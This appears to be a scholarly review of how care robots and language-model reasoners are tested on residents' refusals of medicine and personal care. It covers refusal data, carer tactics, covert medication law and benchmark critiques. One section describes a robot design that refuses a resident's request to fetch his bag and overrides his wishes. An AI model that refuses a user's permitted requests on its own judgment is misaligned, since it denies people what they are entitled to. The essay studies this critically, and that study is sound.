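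Residents averaged almost ten doses a day, and those who were in care all year refused a mean of 1.27 per 100 doses, or about one dose every eight days. At that rate, staff in a home with 70 residents would see about nine refused doses a day. Similarly, a worker interviewed for *Medication refusal in residential aged care homes* (Garratt, Tolton and colleagues, 2026), an Australian study, said refusals happened daily, "but not necessarily the same resident". Nine refused doses could come from only two or three refusal episodes, because a resident who turns down several tablets at once refuses several doses.

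The records also miss many refusals. If a resident said no at eight o'clock and took the tablet at nine, the system stored the dose as administered. The refusals in the data are therefore mostly the ones that staff failed to resolve, but a robot would also have to deal with those that staff resolved.

Refusals were spread very unevenly among residents. The refusal rate had a standard deviation of 4.43 per 100 doses, more than three times the mean. Because the rate cannot fall below zero, a minority of residents must have refused far more than the rest. A resident one standard deviation above the mean would refuse a dose more than once every two days.

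Refusals of hands-on care are more common and are concentrated in particular people. *Factors Related to Rejection of Care and Behaviors Directed towards Others* (Galindo-Garre, Volicer and van der Steen, 2015) used staff assessments of 1,101 residents with dementia in Dutch homes. In the week before the first assessment, 28.7% had resisted care on one to three days and 8.6% on four to six days.

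Chance alone would not produce so many frequent refusers. If every resident had the same chance of resisting each day, independently of other days, that chance would have to be about 6.5% for 37% of residents to resist at least once in a week. Fewer than one of the 1,101 residents would then be expected to resist on four or more days, but 95 did.

There are two possible explanations for repeated refusals. Some residents may be more likely to refuse, perhaps because they understand less of what is happening, or one bad wash may make the next refusal more likely. Under the first explanation, a robot can learn something about the resident from yesterday's refusal, but under the second, its own response yesterday may have caused today's refusal. Weekly counts can't distinguish between the two. Over four assessments in 15 months, Galindo-Garre and colleagues found that resistance tended to rise,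 along with lack of understanding and symptoms of depression. This supports the first explanation but doesn't rule out the second, because the assessments didn't record how staff had responded to each refusal.

### How harm builds up

In the simulation's formula, each missed dose adds less harm than the one before. Harm from real refusals follows no single pattern. A missed shave harms nobody, and one family told care staff to let a man grow a beard rather than upset him. A wet pad is uncomfortable at first, but Backhouse and colleagues list urine burns among the consequences of leaving such care undone, so the second and third refusals in a row are probably worse than the first.

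Some harms appear long after the missed care. Hospital + Healthcare's *One in five aged care residents receive delayed or missed denosumab doses* (2026) reports on aged care residents in Australia who take denosumab for osteoporosis. According to the researchers, missed or late doses rapidly weaken the bones in the spine and raise the risk of fracture. The article covers late and missed doses whatever the reason, but a robot that judged a refusal by how the resident felt the next morning would miss this kind of harm.

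Refusing can also prevent harm. One woman told Garratt and colleagues that she had refused a medicine from temporary staff because it wasn't hers. A worker described a man who sometimes declined his diuretic, which makes people urinate more, when he was going out for the day. But in the simulation, missing a dose always lowers wellbeing. It doesn't include situations like a wrong tablet or a day out, and the resident has no way to mention them.

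Often nobody knows whether there is any harm. *Implementing Pro-social Rule Bending in an Elder-care Robot Environment* (2023), an earlier simulation, covers this problem with a resident who lives alone and tells the robot not to follow her into the bathroom. She usually spends ten minutes there, and the robot lowers her wellbeing score the longer it can't see her. Going in to check is sensible when she never comes out, but the robot also goes in when she is just taking twenty minutes, which violates her autonomy "without any gain". The robot had the same information in both cases when it decided, so a bad outcome doesn't prove that it reasoned badly.

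Galindo-Garre and colleagues note that rejected care can lead to injuries to staff as well as residents. Their statistical model is consistent with a sequence in which a resident understands less, then rejects care, and then becomes physically or verbally aggressive. If so, some injuries happen because a refusal escalates, and a carer who backs off early may prevent them. The medication simulation scores only the autonomy and wellbeing of its one resident, so it doesn't measure harm to staff.

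### What carers say they do

Carers have many more options than follow up, record and alert. In the interviews by Backhouse and colleagues with 12 care-home staff and 20 family carers, a common response was to stop and come back later. Staff in the Australian study did the same with medicines, and many offered a tablet up to three times. New Zealand guidelines also recommend this. The delay is meant to give residents time to reconsider, which respects their right to change their minds. But workers also mentioned that a resident might have forgotten refusing, and in that case a third offer takes advantage of her memory loss.

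Care homes can also change the carer. A senior care assistant said that colleagues usually fetched her when one woman became agitated in the shower, because she was the woman's key worker. In the Australian study, a worker thought a woman with dementia had refused her medicine because the worker was "a very new face". Family carers rarely have this option. One wife phoned her neighbour when her husband was shouting, and her husband stopped as soon as someone from outside the home came in.

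Changing the task works in both settings. One care assistant gave a strip wash to a woman who hated showers, and thought she could check the woman's skin better that way. Others used dry shampoo, or let someone stay in pyjamas. With medicines, the worker who worried less about Panadol would bargain, suggesting the resident take "just the small tablet" and choosing the one that mattered most. The simulation doesn't allow this kind of partial acceptance, because it has only one medicine, which the resident either takes or doesn't.

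Carers also distract and persuade. They talk about the person's interests, or promise a cup of tea once they have checked the pad. Some persuasion is less gentle. A wife described warning her husband "don't you dare" when he raised his fists, and an Australian worker would tell residents that a relative had paid for the medicine and they shouldn't waste it. Garratt and colleagues describe such stories as "small, believable fictions". They are easy to tell and may work, but a resident who realises one is untrue has reason to doubt what the worker says next.

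A few family carers carried on despite objections. One daughter cut her mother's nails as fast as she could while her mother protested that it hurt. Another ignored complaints until they became forceful, because undressing her mother again halfway through would be harder than finishing. Her reasoning depends on timing, which stylized scenarios leave out. Stopping causes little trouble before a task begins but can cause a lot partway through, when the person may be half dressed and cold.

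Backhouse and colleagues are sympathetic to carers but warn that a person may end up neglected if the carer always gives way, and that care becomes abuse if the carer never does. They add that people who knowingly use inappropriate methods probably wouldn't volunteer for an interview or admit to using them, so continuing care despite resistance may be more common than these accounts suggest.

The Australian evidence has a similar gap. The residents interviewed said that staff had respected their refusals, while the workers described many ways around a refusal. Both accounts may be accurate, because the study excluded people with severe dementia and the residents it did interview could mostly explain what they wanted. Garratt and colleagues couldn't establish whether workers used these methods only on residents who lacked capacity. *Medication administration in aged care facilities*, a systematic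 review, reports that staff sometimes persisted regardless of the resident's competence.

### Hidden medicine and the law

All these methods leave the resident some chance to refuse, but hiding a crushed tablet in yoghurt removes that chance. Workers in the Australian study commonly described doing this, and some said the family or prescriber should approve it first. *The Noncompliant Patient in Psychiatry* cites a survey from 2000 that found the practice in 71% of 34 English settings caring for people with dementia.

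*Covert Treatment in Psychiatry* argues that hidden medicine is better than restraint or no treatment, and points out that in severe dementia, restraining someone for one dose does nothing to prevent restraint at the next. That is a fair point, but hidden medicine has the same problem. Every dose has to be hidden, and each time the resident may taste it and start to distrust her food. A carer also often has more options than the argument implies, such as waiting, having another carer try, or asking the prescriber whether the medicine is still needed.

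English guidance allows covert medication only under strict conditions. *When care home staff give medicines without a resident knowing*, from NICE, which issues health and care guidance in England, rules it out for anyone with capacity to decide about their treatment. For a person who lacks capacity, it may happen "very occasionally" if it is in their best interests. NICE's *Quality statement 6* calls for care-home staff, the prescriber, a pharmacist and someone who can speak for the resident to meet first, followed by a plan and regular reviews. The regulator, CQC, also tells providers to consider other ways of giving the medicine and warns that covert sedatives may contribute to depriving a person of their liberty. CQC's *Medicines in health and adult social care* found that providers did not always comply with the Mental Capacity Act when they gave medicines covertly.

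Since 2009, Norwegian law has allowed staff to give physical health care that a patient opposes if the patient lacks capacity to consent, going without the care could cause significant harm, and the care is necessary. Staff must first try to build trust. The Norwegian Board of Health Supervision has described some patients facing unlawful coercion and others going without essential care. In audits from 2023, it found breaches in 19 of 30 cases. Staff did not always notice resistance, and although they often tried to build trust, they planned and evaluated these efforts poorly.

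In both systems, whether an action is legal depends on earlier steps. A robot in England would need information on whether the meeting had taken place, and one in Norway on whether anybody had tried to win the patient's trust. Neither fact appears in a description of the refusal itself. If a robot's success were measured by the number of doses swallowed, hidden medicine would also count as a complete success, because the resident never refuses it.

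### Three days and one dressing

An invented example shows how the best choice on one day can depend on another day. A resident has a sore on her leg and lacks capacity to decide about its treatment. On Monday a nurse comes to change the dressing, and the resident pulls her leg away. The nurse can carry on while a colleague holds the leg, or stop and leave the old dressing in place. The law permits either choice in this example. Nothing is due on Tuesday, but on Wednesday the dressing must be changed, whatever happened on Monday.

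Suppose that holding a patient's leg still to change her dressing causes 4 points of harm on Monday, mostly distress, and leaving the dressing unchanged causes 5 because of the risk of infection. A program that compared only Monday's scores would recommend holding her leg and changing the dressing.

On Wednesday there is no harm if the resident accepts. If she refuses, the harm is 10 points if the nurse changed the dressing on Monday, and 15 if the nurse didn't, because the wound will be worse. If the nurse stopped on Monday, the resident has a 30% chance of refusing on Wednesday. The expected total harm of stopping is therefore 5 + 0.3 × 15, or 9.5 points.

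The total for carrying on depends on how being held down affected her trust. If *p* is the chance that she then refuses on Wednesday, the total is 4 + 10*p*.

| Effect of Monday's force on trust | Chance of refusal on Wednesday | Total if the nurse carries on | Total if she stops | Better choice on Monday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 7 | 9.5 | Carry on |
| Moderate | 50% | 9 | 9.5 | Carry on |
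| Severe | 70% | 11 | 9.5 | Stop |

The answer changes at 55%, but Monday's facts, including the sore, the resistance and both options, are the same in every row. An ethicist shown only those facts therefore couldn't tell which row applies.

Tuesday also matters, even though no care is due. Suppose the nurse visits for a cup of tea and doesn't mention the leg, and this lowers the chance of a refusal on Wednesday by 20 percentage points. If she stopped on Monday, the expected total falls from 9.5 to 6.5. If she used force and severely damaged trust, it falls from 11 to 9. A program that scored Tuesday separately would give the visit no medical benefit and send the nurse elsewhere.

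The direction of the trust effect is plausible. Garratt and colleagues warn that coercive and deceptive ways of getting residents to take medicine risk eroding their trust. But their interviews give no estimate of how much one forced dressing change raises the chance of a refusal two days later. In people with advanced dementia, the effect could be small if they forget the event, or large if they remain afraid after forgetting it. The example can't establish the size of the effect, but it does identify the change in the chance of refusal as the quantity to measure.

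### What a sequential model would need

A one-shot case has room for the harm of each action today. A sequential model adds what each action does to tomorrow. In the usual notation, the expected cost of taking action *a* in situation *s* is:

Q(*s*, *a*) = h(*s*, *a*) + Σ P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) V(*s*′)

Here h is today's harm, P is the chance that the action leads to situation *s*′, and V is the expected total harm from then on if the carer always chooses the best action. In the dressing example, h is the 4 or 5 points on Monday and the sum is Wednesday's expected harm. Stylized scenarios give h but not P or V.

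The formulas in Ramanayake and Nallur's simulation carry the number of missed doses from one medication round to the next, so the harm of going without medicine accumulates, but they carry forward nothing about how the robot behaved. A resident whom the robot reported on Monday and nagged on Tuesday gets the same autonomy scores on Wednesday as one whom it left alone.

To do better, a model would need a fuller description of the situation, including when the resident last accepted the care, the state of her skin or illness, who is offering help, how much of the task is done, and what happened at the last few attempts. It would also need the carers' real options, such as waiting, sending someone else or doing part of the task. Trust is harder to include because nobody can observe it directly. A robot would have to infer it from how the resident reacts when it enters the room, and might do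 well to spend a minute doing so before offering help.

The probabilities are the biggest gap. Estimating them requires records that link each refusal to the carer's response and to what the same resident did next. Existing medication records rarely do this. Garratt and colleagues cite earlier research in which between 52% and 99% of refusals had no note of how or why they occurred. Even good records would need careful handling, because staff are more likely to use force on residents who already refuse often. A model that did not adjust for this would count refusals that would have happened anyway as effects of force.

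Even with better probabilities, the scoring would have an ethical problem. In the first row of the table on dressing, the resident has forgotten Monday by Wednesday, and the model recommends holding her down. The more completely she forgets, the smaller the penalty for using force, because the only later effect the model penalizes is her resistance. If it is wrong to treat someone more roughly because she won't remember it, the model has to account for that wrong, either with a penalty on Monday itself or by limiting which actions the robot may consider.

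## What existing tests of eldercare reasoners show

Researchers have mostly tested eldercare reasoners by asking ethicists whether they agree with what the programs chose. The two main tests of this kind involved at most seven ethicists in total.

### The Ethical Turing Test

Anderson and Anderson ran an Ethical Turing Test on GenEth's principles. The test adapts Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine's intelligence by whether people can tell its conversation from a person's. An ethicist and the program choose actions in the same written dilemmas, and the program passes if a significant number of its answers match the ethicist's. The Andersons don't say what number counts as significant.

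One test used 28 multiple-choice questions covering four areas: reminding patients to take medicine, deciding whether to press a patient who has refused treatment, search and rescue, and driving. The program had already learned from 17 of the cases but not from the other 11. Five ethicists, one of whom worked on the project, answered the questions.

| Ethicist | Answers matching the program | Share |
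|---|---|---|
| The project's own | 28 of 28 | 100% |
| Outsider A | 25 of 28 | 89% |
| Outsider B | 25 of 28 | 89% |
| Outsider C | 24 of 28 | 86% |
| Outsider D | 21 of 28 | 75% |
| All five | 123 of 140 | 88% |
| The four outsiders | 95 of 112 | 85% |

The Andersons report the 88%. The 85% is a better guide because it excludes the project's ethicist, who could hardly disagree with a program built on the project's own verdicts. But even the 85% combines training cases with new ones. GenEth is designed to reproduce every case it learns from, so the 17 questions on training cases compared the outsiders with the people who supplied the training answers. Only the new cases test whether the principle generalises, and the combined total is a poor measure of agreement on them. The outsiders disagreed with GenEth 17 times in all, so their agreement on the new cases could be anywhere from 61% to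 100% without changing the 85%.

The totals also cast doubt on how much the ethicists agreed with one another. All five matched the program on 17 questions, so the 17 disagreements with it fell on the other 11. Because a majority agreed with the program each time, no question had more than two dissenters. Six of the 11 must therefore have had two dissenters and five must have had one. The project's ethicist never dissented, so the four outsiders split evenly on six of the 28 questions.

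The Andersons take the majorities as evidence of consensus, but without their own ethicist, six of those majorities become two-two splits. The Andersons' rule is that a machine shouldn't decide where ethicists genuinely disagree, and these splits look like genuine disagreement.

Of the four areas, the most contested was whether a health worker should try again after a patient refuses treatment. It is also the closest to the problem of a carer whose resident won't be washed. The Andersons reply that nobody is likely to put an autonomous system in charge of such a sensitive decision, and that agreement was clearer on medication reminders. That is reasonable, but it means the test offers the least support for decisions about refused care, which is where a care robot would need it most.

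They also suggest that they could raise the score by rewording the questions to "more pointedly reflect the ethical features involved". There is good reason to do this, because GenEth compares duty scores, whereas an ethicist reads a sentence such as "The driver is mildly exceeding the speed limit" and may imagine facts that the scores leave out. Clearer wording would help ensure that both are evaluating the same case.

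But it would also remove some of the judgment an ethicist has to make. If one question described a patient who pushes a cup away, and another described a patient who understands the risks and firmly refuses the medicine, ethicists would probably agree more on the second, because they would not have to interpret the refusal. A perfect score on questions like the second would show that the program weighs duties as ethicists do once somebody has worked out what the patient means. Such questions would test the principle better, but they would be a worse test of whether a robot could cope with a refusal.

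### Two ethicists rate the medication robots

Ramanayake and Nallur asked two ethicists to rate their four simulated robots in all six medication cases, from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 5 (highly acceptable). The 48 ratings average 4.1, and only one is below 3.

Ramanayake and Nallur asked the ethicists to consider each robot's character, its built-in rules and the stored expert opinion, as well as its behaviour. When a resident had already missed two doses of a blood-pressure tablet, all four robots alerted the care worker at once, but they got different ratings because of these other factors.

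| Robot's character | First ethicist | Second ethicist |
|---|---|---|
| Favours autonomy, avoids risk | 5 | 3 |
| Favours autonomy, accepts risk | 5 | 3 |
| Moderate | 4 | 4 |
| Favours wellbeing, accepts risk | 5 | 5 |

The second ethicist explained the two 3s by saying that robots with such an extreme preference for autonomy should have acted on it, even against the expert's advice. This makes sense as a judgement of whether the robots behaved in character, and Ramanayake and Nallur wanted to show that a care home could tune a robot's character. But the resident would have had the same experience with all four robots, so these ratings can't establish whether alerting the care worker was the right way to treat her.

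The only rating below 3 was a 2, which the second ethicist gave the moderate robot for repeatedly asking about a painkiller after two missed doses. The same ethicist gave a 3 to the cautious robot that favoured autonomy, although it behaved identically in that case. The first ethicist gave both robots a 3.

That 2 is probably the most useful result of the exercise, because it identifies behaviour that a care home would want to fix. However, the resident in the exercise snoozes and acknowledges reminders on a fixed schedule and never gets annoyed, so the ethicists had to imagine how the nagging would affect her.

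The two ethicists gave the same rating in 12 of the 24 combinations of robot and case, and their ratings never differed by more than two points. With only two raters, it's hard to say whether a third would have found the repeated asking unacceptable or only annoying.

### A bag of cigarettes and a missed therapy session

In *ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023 Intelligent Disobedience in an Elderly Care Home*, an entry for a competition at a robotics conference, Paster, Rogers and colleagues (2023) describe a less clear-cut situation than a refused tablet. An invented resident, Mohammed, has respiratory problems and depression, and he misses smoking, which the home forbids. He tells a robot that he wants to relax and asks it to fetch his bag from another room, and the bag may contain cigarettes.

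Here the robot is the one that might refuse. In Paster and colleagues' design, it works through five steps:

1. It keeps some fixed objectives, such as Mohammed's health.
2. It works out what he wants now, which is to relax.
3. It infers how he means to do that. It offers him chewing gum that is already in the room, and when he insists on the bag, it concludes that he wants to smoke.
4. It checks his plan against the fixed objectives and finds a conflict.
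5. It looks for a way out, perhaps by declining and suggesting meditation or a talk with a nurse.

The third step is the weak one, as Paster and colleagues admit. The bag might contain a phone that Mohammed wants for entertainment, in which case he would also turn down the gum and keep asking for the bag, so his insistence is poor evidence of what he wants. They add that their approach assumes Mohammed shares the robot's goal of protecting his health, when he might prefer to smoke.

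They proposed two tests but did not report running either. In the first, a simulation would supply the objectives in advance, and the robot would report only whether it fetches the bag or disobeys. This would skip the inference about the bag, where the robot is most likely to go wrong. In the second, one person would play the resident in a video game and another the robot, and researchers would measure how long the two took to resolve the conflict and how satisfied the resident was. This test is better because a human player could be stubborn in ways the designers hadn't planned, though a healthy volunteer playing Mohammed is still very different from a frightened person with dementia.

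Another approach is to ask people in a care home what a robot should do. Zhong and Schmiedel (2025), in *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, held interviews and focus groups with 23 people connected to one nursing home: five residents, eight caregivers, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders. The discussions were about a robot that would remind residents about therapy sessions and walk them there, including times when a resident didn't want to go.

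Every group said that the robot should then accept the refusal, putting the resident's autonomy before care, but all the groups except the residents wanted it to try to motivate the person first. One therapist said that staff "always try to motivate the residents at least twice", and doubted that a robot could recognise when two more sentences might help and when there was no chance. Therapists also wanted the robot to notify them of refusals.

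These answers matter for the comfort-medicine case because the Andersons treat notifying somebody as a way of overriding the patient, whereas the therapists saw it as part of working together. However, Zhong and Schmiedel recognise that if the robot passes on information about residents' health without their consent, residents may feel that staff are watching them through it.

The shared preference for autonomy also had limits. When residents wanted to walk back from therapy alone, caregivers said safety should come first for those who couldn't judge the danger. Skipping a therapy session is also a fairly mild refusal. The study didn't cover residents who refuse to let anyone change a soiled pad, and people could consistently put autonomy first in the therapy case but not in that one.

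An earlier study by Kim and colleagues, which Zhong and Schmiedel describe, suggests how much the choice of scenario matters. Caregivers and medical staff considered two dilemmas about care robots. They reached similar decisions about an older person who doesn't take medicine despite reminders, but differed over a robot that watches for falls in the bathroom. Medical staff worried about dignity and wanted the filming to stop when the person asked, while caregivers saw the observation as part of their duty. A test with only medication cases would have missed this disagreement.

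### Why test with simple cases

Simple cases let a researcher change one thing at a time. When Ramanayake and Nallur replace a painkiller with insulin and keep everything else the same, any difference in the robot's behaviour must come from the change of medicine. This is rarely possible in real care, where nursing researchers have had difficulty separating the effects of elderspeak from those of pain, unpleasant tasks and a struggle the day before, because these tend to occur together.

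Simple cases are also good at catching gross errors. Two one-line scenarios are enough to show that the Value Driven Agent can't distinguish a refused comfort medicine from a refused heart medicine. Such a test doesn't require filming in a care home or letting a faulty robot bother a resident, and a program that fails it isn't ready for anything harder.

In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), eight contributors answer a 2018 paper in which van Wynsberghe and Robbins questioned the reasons for building machines that make moral decisions. The Andersons, defending their approach, reply that it's unfair to reject the whole field because people can't agree on a few extreme dilemmas. Most of the decisions an eldercare robot makes aren't about life and death. Where ethicists disagree, the Andersons would keep humans in charge.

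They also argue that simple cases expose contradictions. Busy carers can be inconsistent for years without noticing, but if two cases with identical scores get conflicting verdicts, GenEth can't accept both until someone resolves the conflict.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins ask whether a robot should bring a patient a fourth glass of wine. Respect for autonomy favours bringing it, but the duty to prevent harm may count against it. The Andersons reply that a learned principle should be able to resolve such conflicts. If the doctor has told the robot to get in touch when the patient starts drinking heavily, because this could be a sign of depression or could interfere with medication, the robot should contact the doctor and not bring the wine.

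Erica Neely, a philosopher who contributed to the same article, considers more facts about the same glass of wine. She thinks a robot meant only as a second pair of hands should bring it. A care robot probably shouldn't if the patient has agreed to have it look after his health. But patients can withdraw from treatment, and for someone in palliative care the wine might do more good than harm. The Andersons' answer is sensible given their facts, but Neely's discussion suggests that a robot would need many more facts before it could rely on that answer.

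Another contributor, Fabio Fossa, uses a short scenario to show that a robot can be safe and still wrong the person it cares for. He imagines a weak but clear-minded patient who decides to stop eating, but whose care robot keeps feeding her. The robot doesn't physically hurt her, so no safety check would find anything wrong.

*Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) describes simulated dilemmas as the most popular way to evaluate ethical machines, and predicts that engineers will keep using them until someone proposes another objective test. That is a fair practical reason to use dilemmas, but it isn't evidence that a robot that does well on them will do well in a care home.

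In their reply, the Andersons say that ethical robots "must be able to recognize the feelings of the humans" they deal with, and respond properly. Their Ethical Turing Test doesn't cover this requirement. It consists of written questions, so a program could match every ethicist on every question without being able to tell whether anyone was upset.

### Does agreement with ethicists make an answer right?

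A program can match the ethicists' answers and still be wrong if the ethicists are wrong. Hooker and Kim, for example, dispute the Andersons' verdict on the comfort medicine. A program trained on that verdict would get a perfect score from ethicists who shared it, but the score wouldn't show which side is right.

*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point with an analogy from mathematics. A system that perfectly predicted how people answer maths questions would be bad at maths, because it would reproduce their common mistakes, such as believing that division always makes numbers smaller. A 2026 paper in *Nature*, written by a team that includes Google DeepMind researchers, goes further. According to an account from the University of Alabama at Birmingham, it argues that current tests don't prove moral competence in AI models, and that public trust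 depends on showing how and why a model responds as it does.

The best reply is that ethics has no answer sheet, so agreement among careful people is the best evidence available. The Andersons can add that GenEth's reasons are open to inspection. This reply works well for clear cases. If all five ethicists agree that a robot shouldn't report a patient for skipping a medicine when skipping it does her no harm, that is a good reason to think it shouldn't. The reply works much less well for the six questions on which the outsiders split.

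In *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022), LaCroix objects specifically to using moral dilemmas as benchmarks. Philosophers use dilemmas to bring out what our intuitions depend on, not to test whether someone gets the right answer, and they often construct them so that no option is acceptable. Using a dilemma as a benchmark therefore assumes that it has a correct answer, when it was often designed to have none. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) takes up this argument and calls the practice a category mistake.

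This objection is convincing for runaway-trolley problems, but it mostly doesn't apply to the Andersons' medication cases. They chose those cases because they thought ethicists would agree on the answers, so many of them aren't dilemmas in LaCroix's sense. But the more carefully they restrict their test to cases with agreed answers, the less it covers refusals like the tooth cleaning, where nobody could supply an agreed answer.

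*Metaethical Perspectives* adds the objection that, even if there are moral facts and everybody knows them, the examples a system learns from are distributed differently from the situations it will face. In eldercare, for example, MedEthEx learned from cases such as a religious refusal of an antibiotic, whereas care home staff deal every day with residents who pull their arms away or spit out tablets.

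### Choosing on paper and acting

Choices in a written case may also fail to predict conduct, which is a familiar worry about people. Family carers described continuing care despite protests when stopping would have been harder, though they might well have ticked "respect her refusal" on a questionnaire. Zhong and Schmiedel's interviewees were also discussing a robot that had not yet started fetching people for therapy.

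In the Andersons' programs, the same principle that answers the written question also controls the robot, so anger or fatigue won't make it act differently from its answers. If its conduct does differ, the likely cause is the information it receives. A robot that correctly ranks its actions after a refusal will still act wrongly if it registers a coughing fit as "refused medication." The written test can't detect this error because the question states that the patient has refused.

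Language models don't have this guarantee. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar point out in *Beyond Verdicts* that a model's ability to understand moral concepts doesn't predict whether it will act on them. They are fairly optimistic, since developers might use that understanding to train better behaviour. But until someone has checked the behaviour, a model's good answer about a resident who refuses a wash is only weak evidence of what a robot running on that model would do.

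### Language models and irrelevant detail

Snoswell and colleagues reviewed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that tested the moral competence of language models. Their figures suggest that researchers kept their habits from the earlier dilemma tests when they tested these newer systems.

| Feature of the test | Papers (of 69) |
|---|---|
| Fixed cases that don't change as the model responds | 66 |
| Comparison with a reference answer | 52 |
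| Artificial dilemmas | 37 |
| Cases found in the real world | 14 |
| Anything other than text | 5 |
| Whether the model knows when it needs more information | 3 |
| Raw information from which the model must pick out what matters | 1 |

The last two rows matter most for care. A typical test case leaves out irrelevant details and describes the rest in words like "steal" or "lie", which make it clear what is at stake. A carer at a bedside has to work out which details matter and what is at stake without that help.

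Kilov, Hendy and colleagues tested whether tidying cases in this way makes language models look better than they are. They asked six models and members of the public to respond to short cases. Each respondent had to identify the morally relevant features, weigh them, give reasons, reach a conclusion and say what else they would want to know. Other members of the public acted as judges, comparing the responses in pairs. The first experiment used 12 published cases and 590 judges, and the second used 12 new cases and 586 judges. In the new cases, the researchers removed morally loaded language and hid the relevant facts among irrelevant ones.

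They estimated each model's strength as a number β, where 0 means that judges liked its responses as much as the public's. The probability that judges prefer the model's response is:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β))

The table converts their estimates for the first task, identifying the relevant features, into these probabilities.

| Model | Tidy published cases | New cases with irrelevant detail |
|---|---|---|
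| GPT-4o | 58% | No clear difference from the public |
| o1 | 56% | No clear difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No clear difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Four of the six models beat the public on the tidy cases, but none did on the cluttered ones, where three did worse than the public. One of those three, Gemini 1.5 Flash, was still better than the public at identifying what further information it needed.

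The experiment has some weaknesses. The two sets of cases differed in more than their clutter, and the models may have seen the published ones during training. The public's responses weren't typical, because the researchers picked the best of several for each case. The judges found professional philosophers no better than the public on any task, which could mean that philosophers have no special skill here or that the judges couldn't recognise it. All six models are now outdated, so the table doesn't rank current models.

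A second study found that irrelevant text can change a model's verdict. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) collected 30 short stories and 30 images that were pleasant, neutral or unpleasant, such as a picnic or a foul smell. They placed these before unrelated moral questions and tested GPT-4.1 and three small open models (Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 4B).

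In ambiguous scenarios, the stories shifted the probability of choosing a given action by an average of 10 to 21 percentage points, depending on the model and the kind of story. Unpleasant stories also made Llama 3.2 3B about 30 points less likely to choose the moral action in clear-cut scenarios, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run. Gemma 3 4B became 48 points more likely to call other people's everyday behaviour wrong after an unpleasant story.

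These effects are large, but GPT-4.1 is outdated and the other three models are tiny compared with the best models of 2026. The results could still be relevant, because a developer might put a small model on a robot to save money or to keep residents' data in the building.

The most recent study, *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Guyot and colleagues, 2026), tested eight models: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4.20, GLM 5.1, Qwen 3.6 Plus, Nemotron 3 Super and Gemma 4 31B. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since released newer models, but these eight are far closer to current systems than the models tested in the other studies.

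The researchers had GPT-5.4 write the scenarios and selected 1,000 of them. Each model listed the morally relevant features of a scenario, first without noise and then with noise added. The noise was one of Shaw, Hahn and colleagues' stories, irrelevant details, or an unrelated chat. If the noise is irrelevant, a competent model should list much the same features both times. Comparing the two lists avoids having to decide which features are correct.

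To compare the lists, they converted the text into vectors, long strings of numbers that represent its meaning, and measured how closely the vectors pointed in the same direction. A score of 1 means the same direction. Lists from unrelated scenarios averaged 0.61, which serves as a rough baseline. The eight models averaged between 0.80 and 0.86. A much weaker model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, scored close to the baseline in several conditions, which suggests that the measure can detect failure.

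The noise often changed how many features the models listed. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues think the models were mostly dividing up the same content differently, but they accept that their measure might be too coarse to detect a real change. This would matter in care, because a comparison of overall meaning could score "she refuses because she wants privacy" and "she refuses because her shoulder hurts" as close, even though they call for different responses.

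The researchers stress that stable answers are not necessarily correct. A model that always answered "autonomy, harm and dignity" would be perfectly stable and useless. The researchers also caution against drawing conclusions about practice from how a model reasons about cases in text.

The 2026 studies are compatible because they measured different things in different models. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues looked at verdicts, while Kilov, Guyot and colleagues looked at lists of features. A model could list the same considerations before and after a story about a foul smell and still weigh them differently. But the newer results make it harder to argue that language models in general miss what matters as soon as a case contains irrelevant details.

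None of these researchers designed their test around refusals of personal care, and their method would be hard to transfer because it depends on knowing beforehand which details are irrelevant. In their 2025 paper, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues give the day of the week, the lighting and a person's clothing as examples of details that people rightly ignore when they find someone injured in the street. All three can matter when a resident refuses a wash. It may be the day when her daughter usually helps her, the bathroom may be too dim for her to recognise the carer, and her clothes may be wet.

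## What a test on real refusal episodes would have to include

The writer of a case decides whether to mention that the bathroom was dim. A film of care includes the light, the wet clothes and the time of day, and a program has to work out which of them matter. Film is a good starting point for a harder test, but it can't cover everything a care robot might get wrong. Developers of clinical AI often deal with this limit by testing in stages. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* sets out six stages for a program that helps choose heart drugs: tests on past records, tests at other sites, a silent run beside clinicians, early use, a randomized trial, and monitoring afterwards.

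An eldercare reasoner could go through three broader stages.

| Stage | What the reasoner faces | What the stage can show | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded care | Film, sound and care notes | Whether it notices refusals and interprets them sensibly | How the resident would have answered a different act |
| A resident who reacts | Actors and simulated residents | What its own conduct leads to | Whether real residents would react the same way |
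| Real care | Live care, first silently and then under supervision | How it copes with ordinary days and, under supervision, how residents fare | Rare errors, and homes unlike those in the trial |

### Filming consecutive episodes

Researchers would choose the shifts in advance and film all the care that participating residents receive during them, whether or not anyone refuses. If they selected refusals afterwards, they would tend to choose the clear ones, and the reasoner's developers would know that every clip contained a refusal. The test should also include washes without a refusal, because otherwise a robot that treats every grimace as a refusal would appear accurate.

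This footage is hard to get. None of the patients in the hospital recordings that O'Brien and colleagues analysed had the capacity to consent, so the team followed the Mental Capacity Act and asked a relative or friend for advice about including each one (Pilnick, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023, *Conversation Analysis Based Simulation (CABS)*). They filmed care involving medicines, meals and wound dressings but, for ethical reasons, did not film intimate care. *How does a video feedback intervention work for people with dementia* describes a protocol for filming in nursing homes to help staff improve their interactions with residents. A counsellor first asks the resident's legal representative for permission, and stops recording if the resident becomes distressed.

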